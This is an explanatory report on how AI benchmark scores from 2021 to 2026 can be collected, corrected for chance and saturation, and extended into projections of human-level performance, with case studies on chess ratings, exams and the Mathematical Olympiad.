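# Five years of AI capability progress, and how to project benchmark trends toward human and superhuman levels

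## Comparing 2021 with 2026: the exercise and its terms

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, with rules for scoring the answers, that they give to one model after another. To make a benchmark projection, a forecaster plots the scores against the models' release dates, fits a line through them, and extends it to estimate when models will match or surpass a skilled person. Such scores now span 2021 to 2026 for chess, exam questions, programming, translation and work with images.

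The simplest way to compare models across those years is to give them the same request and read the answers side by side, without scoring them. The magazine Asterisk did this in 2023 because its writers wanted to see how progress looked to non-experts, which test results did not show them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, later gave fourteen requests to five of its own models, one each from 2018, 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025. One was for a 50-word story about a toaster that becomes sentient.

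The 2018 model produced a few lines about an idea that can be killed and didn't mention a toaster. The 2019 model produced more instructions instead of a story, including one to write 100 words about "BBWA members". The 2021 model wrote about a toaster that wakes to the sound of a voice, grows to love it, hears that a newer model will replace it and starts burning the bread. That story runs to 84 words and stops in mid-sentence, possibly because the settings limited output length. The 2023 story has an ending and exactly 50 words, and the 2025 story has 49 words. The models began to stick to the subject between 2019 and 2021, and to the requested length between 2021 and 2023. It is hard to tell from this request what improved after 2023.

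Readers of the page did not agree about it either. OpenAI also asked for a limerick about a dog, and only the three later models produced anything like one. In *OpenAI Progress*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one reader granted that the models had got better at limericks but found the results less interesting with each generation. Another thought the newer models wrote surprisingly badly. In the blog post *GPT-1 was a comedic genius*, the writer often likes the 2018 answers best because they are funny. None of these readers is exactly mistaken, because they are judging different qualities. A trend line has to track one quality, judged by the same rule every year.

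### How the models work, and what changed

A language model is a program that estimates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. In training, a computer runs the model over a very large amount of text and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) a little each time a prediction is wrong. To write, the model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text, and repeats. The text the user supplies at the start is called the prompt.

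This procedure doesn't make the model answer questions. The MIT Press Reader's *The Living History and Surprising Diversity of Computer-Generated Text* describes the early GPT models as pure text generators, which continued a prompt with whatever seemed statistically to follow. This explains the odd answers of 2018. When OpenAI asked GPT-1 about the taxes on a casino win, the model continued with a story scene in which someone called Eddie apologises to a boy.

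GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, made prompting much more useful. A user could start the prompt with a few solved examples, such as "bread: pain" and "sea: mer", then write "cheese:" and let the model supply the French word. These are called few-shot examples, and a "five-shot" score is measured with five of them before each question. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026), a review of the period, explains that the examples could replace further training on many tasks, because they change only the prompt and not the model's parameters.

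Much of the progress came from scaling up training. Training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text. According to the introductory site AISafety.info, the largest models of 2024 used billions of times more compute than the largest of 2010, before counting any improvement in software. A reader of that article objected that growth in inputs is no evidence of growth in abilities. Someone replied that the distinction was fair, and that this was why the success of scaling had come as a surprise. The objection seems right for projections, as far as it goes, because compute may help explain a trend in scores but the scores themselves have to come from tests.

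The other large change was in how models are trained. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, some procedure grades it, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make highly graded outputs more likely. In 2022 OpenAI used grades based on human preferences to make its models follow instructions, and ChatGPT, released that November, brought the result to the general public. From 2024 developers also gave models problems with checkable answers, such as in mathematics or programming, and rewarded correct attempts. Models trained this way write out long working before they answer, so they are called reasoning models. OpenAI describes its own in these terms in its GPT-5 documentation. The first public one, a preview of OpenAI's o1, came out in September 2024.

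OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, published in December 2026, describes reasoning models as central to the capability gains of the previous two years. OpenAI sells these models and has an interest in saying so, but Kaliaperumal's independent review also treats them as a break from earlier methods. A single trend line from 2021 to 2026 therefore spans at least one change of method, and it takes a check of the data to tell whether the slope changes at that point.

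### What a score means

A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right, and it can depend a good deal on the test conditions. Kaliaperumal gave 100 school mathematics problems to a small open model. The model solved 58 with one attempt at each problem, and 62 with four attempts and a vote among the answers. At least one of the four attempts was right on 79 problems. All three scores are valid, but a chart that mixed them would show progress where the model had not changed.

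Guessing also earns points. On a question with four options a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so the chance level of the test is 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a broad exam of four-option questions. That sounds like nearly half of the way to a perfect score, but only 18.9 of those points lie above chance, out of a possible 75. Subtracting the chance level and rescaling gives

(score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.439 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.25,

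or about a quarter of the way. Where the model has to write the answer itself, the chance level is close to zero and the correction hardly matters.

Tests stop being informative at both ends of the scale, as the toaster stories show. Suppose a model earns one point for a complete story about a sentient toaster that is within two words of the requested fifty. The models of 2018, 2019 and 2021 all score zero, although the 2021 story is plainly far better than the other two outputs. The models of 2023 and 2025 both score one, even if the later model is the better writer. The score changes only between 2021 and 2023, so a forecaster who had only these scores would see a sudden jump, although the answers improved in stages.

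A test is saturated when the leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. On a test of 500 questions, for example, the best model might score 97% and the fifth-best 96%. The standard error of a score *s* on *n* questions, meaning the typical size of the error due to the luck of which questions are on the test, is √(*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n*). This is 0.8 points for the best model, 0.9 for the fifth-best, and about 1.2 for the gap between them. The one-point gap is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to luck.

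Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this reasoning into an index and applied it to 60 text benchmarks, many of them found in model developers' reports. The index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error. It approaches 1 as the top models become indistinguishable. In the standard error, they replace the number of questions, *n*, with its square root to keep very large tests from dominating. For the 500-question example, this raises the gap's standard error to about 5.5 points and gives an index of 0.97. They classify an index of at least 0.7 as high saturation and at least 0.9 as very high.

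By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high, according to the summary of the results in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in model evaluation. The count depends on how the index is defined. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead of its square root, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their ranking hardly changed. The index also takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so a test on which five models are stuck together at 40% can look saturated too. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and point out that a new kind of model may end it. It is also unclear how long a benchmark lasts before it saturates. Akhtar and colleagues report in their abstract that saturation rises with age, but the rates quoted in *EvalSafetyGap* are 54.5% for benchmarks over five years old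 and 42.9% for those under two, a difference that is not statistically significant.

Saturation is also different from reaching human level. A test remains useful after models exceed the human score if it can still measure differences between them.

Very few tests can measure progress over the full five years. When Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, tried to compare GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, it found that most of the benchmarks on which GPT-3 had a non-trivial score were saturated before GPT-5 came out. The models of 2021 would have scored close to zero on a test hard enough for 2026. A forecaster therefore has to link a series of progressively harder tests or find a measure with no ceiling, and either choice adds its own assumptions.

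### Which models stand for each date

"2021" means models public by December of that year, and four from OpenAI represent it. GPT-3 is the general language model, and Codex is GPT-3 with further training on code. CLIP rates how well a caption fits a picture. The first DALL·E made pictures from written descriptions, though outsiders saw only the samples OpenAI published.

Scores should be plotted at the model's release date. GPT-3's scores date from May 2020, about six and a half years before the newest models of 2026. A forecaster who plots them at December 2021 shortens that interval to under five years and overstates the yearly gain by about a third.

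There are many models to choose from for 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from three American developers within ten days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the date on its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November and two more Gemini 4 models by the 18th, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. This report uses these models to represent late 2026 wherever results for them exist. Independent testers cannot keep up with every release, though. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a report in a Hindi-language newspaper, counts 44 models that year from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta alone. The newest score on a given test may therefore belong to a model from a few months earlier, such as GPT-6 Astra (September) or Claude Opus 5 (July).

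No single model leads on every test, so "the frontier" in 2026 means the best score by any model on each one. This overstates what any one system can do, though apparently only by a little. On fourteen benchmarks from mid-2026, Kaliaperumal found that the best single model averaged 97.6% of the top score on each.

### General models and systems built for one task

Mixing general language models with systems built for a single task distorts the comparison much more. Before GPT-3, the standard practice was to fine-tune a pretrained model by training it further on examples of the one task developers wanted done. Google's T5, fine-tuned this way, scored 90.3 in 2019 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-comprehension tasks. GPT-3 scored 71.8 a year later from a few examples in the prompt. A chart with both scores on one line shows ability falling by 18.5 points in a year, when in fact a general model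 could now do passably, without special training, what had previously required it.

A chart that starts with specialised systems and ends with language models can also mislead. Chess programs beat every human player long before language models could finish a game, so joining their results would not show the progress of either. By late 2026, the two kinds of system had begun to compete directly in some fields. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 did better than most purpose-built robot-control systems on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Anthropic reported this result about its own model, and some specialised systems may still be ahead. It is safer to keep a separate series for each kind and to say which one a human-level date refers to.

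### The steps of a projection

1. Collect the scores, with the release date of each model and the conditions of each test.
2. Check them, and remove or correct those that are not comparable.
3. Mark human level, stating which people took the test and how they did.
4. Choose a scale for the vertical axis, since equal steps in percentage points are rarely equal steps in ability.
5. Fit a line to the scores and extend it, with a range of error.
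6. Backtest the method: fit it to the early scores only, and see how well it predicts the later ones.
7. Interpret the date at which the line crosses human level, including what the test leaves out.

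## Chess

Chess is a good place to start collecting scores because it has no maximum mark, as a stronger model can always play a stronger opponent. Chess engines, which are programs built for the game, have also been around for so long that their ratings run from beginner level to far above the world champion. General language models are still within the human range on the 2026 ratings.

### How Elo ratings work

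Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. The gap between two ratings predicts the score when the players meet, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point. A player rated *R* who faces an opponent rated *R*ₒ has an expected score of

*E* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*ₒ − *R*) ÷ 400)).

For a player who is 200 points stronger, the exponent is −0.5. Since 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, *E* is 1 ÷ 1.316, or about 76%. A 400-point lead gives 91%.

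Predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change them. A rating therefore has meaning only within the pool of players whose games produced it. The leaderboard of *LLM Chess*, a benchmark for language models, carries a warning not to compare ratings from the website Chess.com with those of FIDE, the international chess federation.

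Testers usually rate a language model by playing it against engines whose ratings they treat as known. The model's estimated rating is the value of *R* at which its expected scores add up to the points it won. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind that leaderboard, also gives a formula for the standard error. The error is about 347 ÷ √*n* points for *n* games against evenly matched opponents, and larger when the games are lopsided. The 95% margin after 30 games is therefore at least ±124 points.

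### How a language model plays

An engine such as Stockfish tries out moves and replies, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move with the best prospects. A language model in the simplest set-up does not search this way. It receives the game so far as text, for instance "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and continues it as it would any other text. It has no board, so it has to infer the position from the list of moves, and when it gets this wrong it may write an illegal move. Reasoning models can work through variations in words before they answer, which is closer to an engine's search.

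A model can learn a good deal about chess from move lists alone. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a small model, with 50 million parameters, that was trained to predict the next character of such lists without being told the rules. It won 64% of its games against Stockfish's lowest level, rated about 1300, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. In a sample of 100 games, every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't simply copying.

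A model whose moves are legal 99.8% of the time can still fail to complete a game legally. If it makes 40 moves per game and its errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are legal is 0.998^40, or about 92%, so about one game in 13 would contain an illegal move. Some testers let the model try again and others provide a list of legal moves, and these choices can change the result considerably.

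### From GPT-2 to the chat models

The experiments nearest to 2021 used GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. In *The Chess Transformer*, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020) fine-tuned GPT-2 on written records of games and found that it could play from text alone. *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents* (2020) turned about 23,000 games into English sentences, such as "White moves pawn from c2 to c4", and trained a smaller GPT-2 on them. The model then wrote plausible games with common openings and legal pawn moves. Both models were trained on chess, so these results belong with the specialised systems and can't be the basis for a 2021 score for general models.

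The first general model to play chess well was, surprisingly, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023. It continues text and follows simple instructions but isn't a chat model. Carlini, a computer scientist who plays casually, reported that it could beat him, while GPT-4 could not finish a game against him without a few illegal moves. Early testers put the new model's rating at about 1800 and saw no illegal moves. For *Debunking the Chessboard*, a blog post from the same year, Mathieu Acher ran hundreds of games against engines of various strengths. He estimated the model's rating at about 1750 and found illegal moves in 16% of games. At that rate, someone who plays five games has a 42% chance of seeing none, so the early testers could easily have missed them.

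Later chat models played much worse. In 2024, the blogger Dynomight set 13 language models against Stockfish on its lowest difficulty, and Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) describes gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the one surprise. In an early version of LLM Chess, Saplin had chat models play against a program that picks legal moves at random. The models could ask for a list of legal moves, but none won any of its 30 games.

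Dynomight suggested four explanations:

- Large models can play chess, but the further training that turns them into chat assistants spoils the ability.
- OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games.
- Some model architectures suit chess better than others.
- Other kinds of training data compete with the chess.

The first explanation doesn't fit every developer's models, because in other families the untuned versions were hardly better than the chat versions. The second is plausible, since OpenAI has said that GPT-4's training data included games by players rated above 1800, and the instruct model may well have been trained on similar games. But GPT-4 still lost track of the board despite that training. For OpenAI's models, a mixture of the first two explanations seems most likely to me of the four, though outsiders can't inspect the training data to confirm it.

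For a forecaster the episode is awkward, because newer general models lost an ability that an older one had.

### Reasoning models and tournaments

Reasoning models did much better than other models in tests by Kolasani and colleagues, who first had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. A model could ask to see the board and the legal moves, but it got no record of earlier moves. It lost if it made three invalid attempts in a row or spent ten exchanges without moving. Models without reasoning won 0.7% of their games on average and lost 71.9% in one of these two ways. Reasoning models won 45.4% on average, and one of them, OpenAI's o3 on its medium setting, won all 30.

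The strongest models then played Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable skill, in sets of 30 games per level. o3, on its low setting, earned a rating of about 758 on a scale tied to Chess.com, only slightly above the average player there.

In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions, held a knockout chess tournament for eight general-purpose models. Matches lasted at most four games, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, and o3 won. Four games are far too few to rate a player, so the organisers based their leaderboard on more than 40 matches between each pair of models. Chessdom, a chess news site, reports that these matches were text-only and without tools.

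*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan et al., 2026) describes a later round with models available by February 2026. Each pair played 40 games, half with each colour. Models saw the position and the moves so far, but not a list of legal moves, and lost the game after four invalid attempts at a move. Gemini 3 Pro came first with a rating of 1325, ahead of o3 with 1009 and GPT-5.2 with 933. These ratings can't be compared with human ones, because the scale sets the weakest model to zero, but the gaps between them have their usual meaning. Gemini's 316-point lead over o3 predicts a score of about 86% against it.

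The models kept playing the Sicilian Defence, so the organisers ran a second competition in which games started from 20 popular openings. The ranking stayed similar, so a few memorised lines are unlikely to have determined it. Google runs the contest and makes the Gemini models, but testers outside Google have also ranked a Gemini model first.

### The ratings of 2026

In the newest of these tests, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) of Princeton University had each model play 32 games against eight engines and tied the results to the ratings of Lichess, a free chess site. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071. The median grandmaster has a Lichess rating of 2730 in blitz, a fast form of the game. By the Elo formula, Gemini would score about 4.5% against that player. The 130-point gap between the two models could be luck, since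 its standard error is at least 87 points with 32 games each. Both models are older than the flagships of autumn 2026.

Other tests rate the same Gemini model far lower. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) lists it at 1869 on a separate AI Chess Leaderboard and 1511 on LLM Chess. The lowest rating, 1149, deserves less trust because it comes from *ChessBench* (2026), a write-up generated by the AI model Claude. *ChessBench* also gives Gemini a "coherence" of 0.81, which is the share of legal moves multiplied by the share of games without an illegal move. If that is right, up to 19% of Gemini's games contained an illegal move. Different player pools and rules for illegal moves probably account for much of the spread in ratings, but nobody has separated the causes.

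The choice of series matters even more for the slope. Ratings rose about 450 points in three years, from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's 1750 in 2023 to Gemini's 2201 in 2026, if one ignores the difference in scales. On LLM Chess, the leading score rose about 425 points in under nine months, from GPT-5's 1087 to Gemini's 1511. Gemini's remaining 529 points to the median grandmaster would take three and a half years at the slower pace and less than a year at the faster one.

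### Systems built for chess

Specialised systems are well past that point. DeepMind's chess transformer uses the same type of neural network as a language model, but it reads a board position and estimates the value of every legal move. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained the 270-million-parameter model on 10 million games that Stockfish had evaluated. It reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans without any search. However, it learned from Stockfish's evaluations and can only play chess.

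Bhaskar and colleagues built Queen, a hybrid that explains its moves in English and has a rating of 2697. It includes a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero, so its rating doesn't belong on a trend line for general models either. The engines themselves are stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela from an April 2026 list of computer players.

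### How long engines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the human range at ratings from about 800, for a beginner, to 2882, the highest on record. Engines took about 49 years to cross that range, gaining an average of 42 points a year.

Chess engine ratings rose faster before 2005 than after. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* tracks each year's top machine on a Swedish list of chess computers, running on the hardware of its day. The list starts in 1984 with a machine rated 1631, about the strength of a club player. By 2005, the program Shredder 9 had passed the best humans. If that means a rating of 2800 to 2900, engines gained 550 to 600 points a decade. Stockfish's rating of 3652 comes from a different list with a different rating pool. If the two lists are treated as one scale anyway, engines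 have gained roughly 350 to 400 points a decade since 2005.

The date when programs overtook the best humans is also uncertain. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirteen years after that club-level machine, but it ran on special hardware. Programs on ordinary computers passed the best humans about eight years later, according to the Swedish list. AI Impacts counts about 11 years from the start of superhuman play to the best engines of 2020, which would put the start around 2009. Correspondence chess players, who have days for each move, may have stayed ahead of programs even longer.

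Chess engines took two decades to go from the level of a good amateur to that of the best player in the world, and they kept improving after that. A model at amateur level on another task may likewise have much further to improve. The number of years varies by task, though. AI Impacts found that Go programs took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, while image classification took only three years to go from untrained to trained human level.

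The difference may be partly due to how fast the inputs grow. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30–50% of engines' rating gains to faster computers and the rest to better algorithms. Processor speeds on the Swedish list rose 300-fold between 1984 and 2005, far less than training compute for the largest AI models has grown since 2010. The comparison is rough because the first figure concerns compute for playing and the second compute for training. Still, it gives some reason to expect language models to cross the human range in chess faster than engines did. The 425-point gain on LLM Chess fits that expectation, since engines would have needed about seven years to gain as much at their 1984–2005 pace.

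## Exams and expert questions

Exams have a maximum score, unlike chess ratings. Each time models came close to it, researchers wrote a harder exam, so the record since 2020 consists of short periods of rising scores on different exams instead of one long series. The questions have gone from school subjects to problems that professional mathematicians find hard.

### School subjects and contest mathematics

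*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the exam on which GPT-3 scored 43.9%. It has 15,908 four-option questions on 57 subjects, taken from practice exams and other free online material. They range in level from elementary mathematics to professional law. In one medical question, a man has low blood calcium after surgery for thyroid cancer, and the test-taker must pick the damaged blood vessel.

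GPT-3's knowledge was very uneven. It got 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, about the same as guessing. UnifiedQA, a model fine-tuned on other question-answering tests, did slightly better than GPT-3 overall, reaching 48.9% in 2020. In December 2021, DeepMind reported 60% for Gopher, which it did not release.

The date when models reached human level on MMLU differs by more than four years depending on whether they are compared with crowd workers or experts. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, so GPT-3 was ahead of them from the start. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert level at 89.8%, using the marks of 95th-percentile candidates where available and educated guesses elsewhere. In Kaliaperumal's series, GPT-4 came close with 86.4% in March 2023, and o1 passed the estimate with 91.8% in late 2024.

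The same group published a harder test in March 2021. For MATH, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, gathered 12,500 problems from US school competitions. The model has to write the answer itself, and a program compares it with the correct one. In an easy example, Tom has one red, one green and one blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver works out how many different pairs he can choose. (There are seven: a yellow pair and six pairs of two colours.)

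GPT-3 solved 5.2% of the problems. The best model, a GPT-2 with extra training on mathematics, solved 6.9%. Models did worse when they wrote out their working before the answer, a step reasoning models now depend on. Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would get much further.

In June 2022, Google's Minerva solved 33.6% of the MATH problems with one attempt at each, and 50.3% when its final answer was the most common one among many attempts. OpenAI reported 94.8% for o1 in September 2024, on a sample of 500 problems. Hendrycks and colleagues had given 20 of the problems to a few university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%, losing marks only through arithmetic errors. The medallist's score is based on only 20 problems, so it is too imprecise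 to show that o1 was better.

### The bar exam and medical licensing

OpenAI made a much more direct comparison with people in March 2023, when it announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. US law graduates take the bar exam to qualify as lawyers. The Uniform Bar Exam combines multiple-choice questions with essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213, which OpenAI placed around the bottom 10%.

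A percentile is the share of a group that scored lower, so the same score can have different percentiles in different groups. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) found that GPT-4's score of 298 does fall near the 90th percentile among people who took the February exam in Illinois. But many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, and they score well below the usual level. Martínez then compared GPT-4 with other groups.

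| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | GPT-4's percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | – |
| July candidates in Illinois | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The last two rows are less certain than the others because Martínez had to make statistical assumptions to estimate them. The essay figures may also overstate GPT-4's performance. Martínez could reproduce the model's multiple-choice score but found several problems with the essay grading.

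Whether GPT-4 had reached human level by 2023 depends on who it is compared with. It had passed the typical candidate. It was roughly level overall with the typical person who qualifies as a lawyer, but far behind on the essays, which are arguably the part closest to a lawyer's work. OpenAI's claim was true of one group of candidates, but most readers will have taken "test-takers" to mean people taking the exam for the first time.

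Medical exams provide a longer series. *What Disease Does This Patient Have?* (Jin and colleagues, 2020) collected questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and the best program of the time answered 36.7% of the English ones correctly. Google's Flan-PaLM reached 67.6% in December 2022, above the pass mark of around 60%. In November 2023 Microsoft researchers got just over 90% from GPT-4, though only with a procedure that chose worked examples for each question and combined several answers. Human candidates at the 95th percentile score about 87% on the real exam, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Models thus went from well below a pass to the level of very strong candidates on these multiple-choice questions in about three years.

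### Graduate science

GPQA, from November 2023, attempted to use questions that a web search would not answer. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's 448 four-option questions. Specialists got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got only 34%, although they could use the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. In a typical chemistry question, the solver follows a chain of reactions and works out how many distinct forms the final product has.

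Most developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that two specialists answered correctly and most non-specialists did not. No model from 2021 has a well-known score on it. The nearest is GPT-3.5, from 2022, which scored 28% according to *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* by the blogger baoilleach (2026). The standard error on 198 questions is 3.2 points, so this score may be no better than the 25% expected from guessing.

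OpenAI's later models scored 36% (GPT-4, March 2023), 49% (GPT-4o, August 2024), 76% (o1, December 2024) and 91% (GPT-5.2, December 2025). The largest gain, 27 points, came with the first reasoning models. GPT-6 Astra reached 96.0% in September 2026, with about eight wrong answers. Vellum, a software company that went through OpenAI's results table, called this the highest published score. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 93% ten months earlier, and the gap of about 3 points is only slightly larger than its standard error of 2.3 points.

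The blogger baoilleach objects to the common practice of calling a score superhuman if it exceeds the expert result of 69.7% on the Diamond questions. Nobody expects a biologist to do well on the physics questions, so a model could beat the average of experts who answer everything and still lose to each of them in their own subject. This objection assumes that the experts behind the 69.7% answered questions outside their fields, and baoilleach could not find the original source for the figure. The blogger's other objection, which doesn't depend on that assumption, is that three specialists answering together should get everything right, so the test has no room for a superhuman score.

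### Humanity's Last Exam

By early 2025, a test had to cover rarer knowledge to be difficult for AI models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects, collected from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics. Its organisers came from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. One question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another requires the solver to find the closed syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew, following recent research on medieval pronunciation.

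Contributors had to try each question on leading models first, and the organisers generally accepted only those the models got wrong. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, from which human reviewers chose the final set. Not surprisingly, GPT-4o then scored only 2.7% and o1 only 8.0%.

The selection lowers the scores of 2024 models because it removes questions they happened to answer correctly. The questions were not filtered against later models, so a trend line that starts at the launch scores is steeper than the real improvement. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes in scores near zero mean little.

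The later scores come from tests under different conditions. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's deep research scored 26.6%, nearly tripling the record within weeks of the exam's launch. But this agent could search the web for up to half an hour, while the earlier models had answered from memory. A year later, Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* gave the best score as 48.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025, so on this count they were slightly too optimistic. By September 2026, according to figures Vellum relays, Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 65.0% with tools and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%.

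That month the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the questions. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on it with 80.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 72.2%. Not all of the 15-point difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 is progress, because the questions and conditions also changed. Live Science puts human experts at about 90% in their own fields, which is still above the best model, although no single person could get near 80% across all the subjects.

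### FrontierMath

FrontierMath has the hardest questions of this series. Epoch AI built it with more than 70 mathematicians and introduced it in November 2024, when the best models solved under 2% of the problems. Most answers are numbers or formulas that are nearly impossible to guess. One published sample problem requires constructing a degree-19 polynomial that meets several conditions and computing its value at 19, a 25-digit number.

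The first notable score was about 25%, which OpenAI announced for its model o3 in December 2024. The score led to a dispute when it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to nearly all the problems and solutions, as *Thinking Machines* (2025) recounts. Epoch AI had kept back only 50 problems for independent tests. Both organisations said a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the rest. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it the following April. That doesn't prove OpenAI broke the agreement, since the released model differed from the one announced and probably used less computing time. In September 2025 the leading score was still just under 25%, by GPT-5, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026).

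Epoch AI had meanwhile added a fourth tier of 50 problems, which professors and postdocs had designed as short research projects, and thought some might stay unsolved by AI for decades. The best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5% (QbitAI, 2026, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*). By May 2026, the research system in *AI co-mathematician* (2026) had solved 23 of 48 problems (48%). Epoch AI's staff entered the problems themselves so that the developers never saw them, but the system could call its underlying models any number of times.

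According to The Next Web (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 83.0%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%. QbitAI reports that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Some of the jump after May probably comes from a correction in June, when Epoch AI fixed or removed faulty problems, leaving 43. Before the correction, a model that correctly solved a problem with a wrong official answer got no credit.

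### How long each exam lasted

There is no agreed moment at which a test is used up. The first score above 90% is a rough but convenient marker.

| Test | Launch | First score above 90% | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 2024 | about 4 years |
| MATH | March 2021 | September 2024 | 3½ years |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | November 2025 | 2 years |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | not yet | – |
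| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 months |

These times also depend on the mix of questions in each test, so they don't by themselves show that progress has sped up more than threefold. Suppose that models gain one level of difficulty each year. If a test's questions are spread evenly over four levels, the score takes four years to climb steadily to 100%. If all the questions are at the fourth level, the score stays at zero for three years and rises to 100% in the fourth. MMLU resembles the first test because it mixes elementary and professional questions, and FrontierMath Tier 4 resembles the second. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't fit this pattern. It is older than Tier 4 and has outlasted it, perhaps because so many of its questions need obscure facts that models can't work out by reasoning.

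Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, now lists GPQA Diamond, the 500-problem version of MATH and the original Humanity's Last Exam as legacy tests on its methods page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Of the exams in the table, only Humanity's Last Exam is still in the company's main index, in a version called HLE-Diamond.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad avoids two weaknesses of these tests. Its problems are new each July, and contestants have to write full proofs instead of just giving an answer. They get six problems, three on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. However, a proof needs a human marker, and it matters here who that is.

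- **2024:** Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together got 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Two mathematicians marked the proofs: Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems. People had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for one of them.
- **2025:** An advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think got 35 points, exactly enough for gold. It read the problems in English and worked within the contest's time limit, and the olympiad's own coordinators marked its proofs. OpenAI announced 35 points for an experimental model, but the markers were three former medallists whom OpenAI had recruited.
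- **2026:** Anthropic reported a perfect 42 for Claude Opus 5. According to Kaliaperumal, the model worked without tools after the contest, and Anthropic used its own grading protocol.

The 2024 systems were built for mathematics, so they belong with the specialised systems. For general models the series covers only two years, and only Google's 2025 result was officially marked. The OpenAI and Anthropic results are company claims, which may well be right, since anyone with enough training can check a published proof. But marking requires judging gaps in a proof, and a single point decided the medal in 2024.

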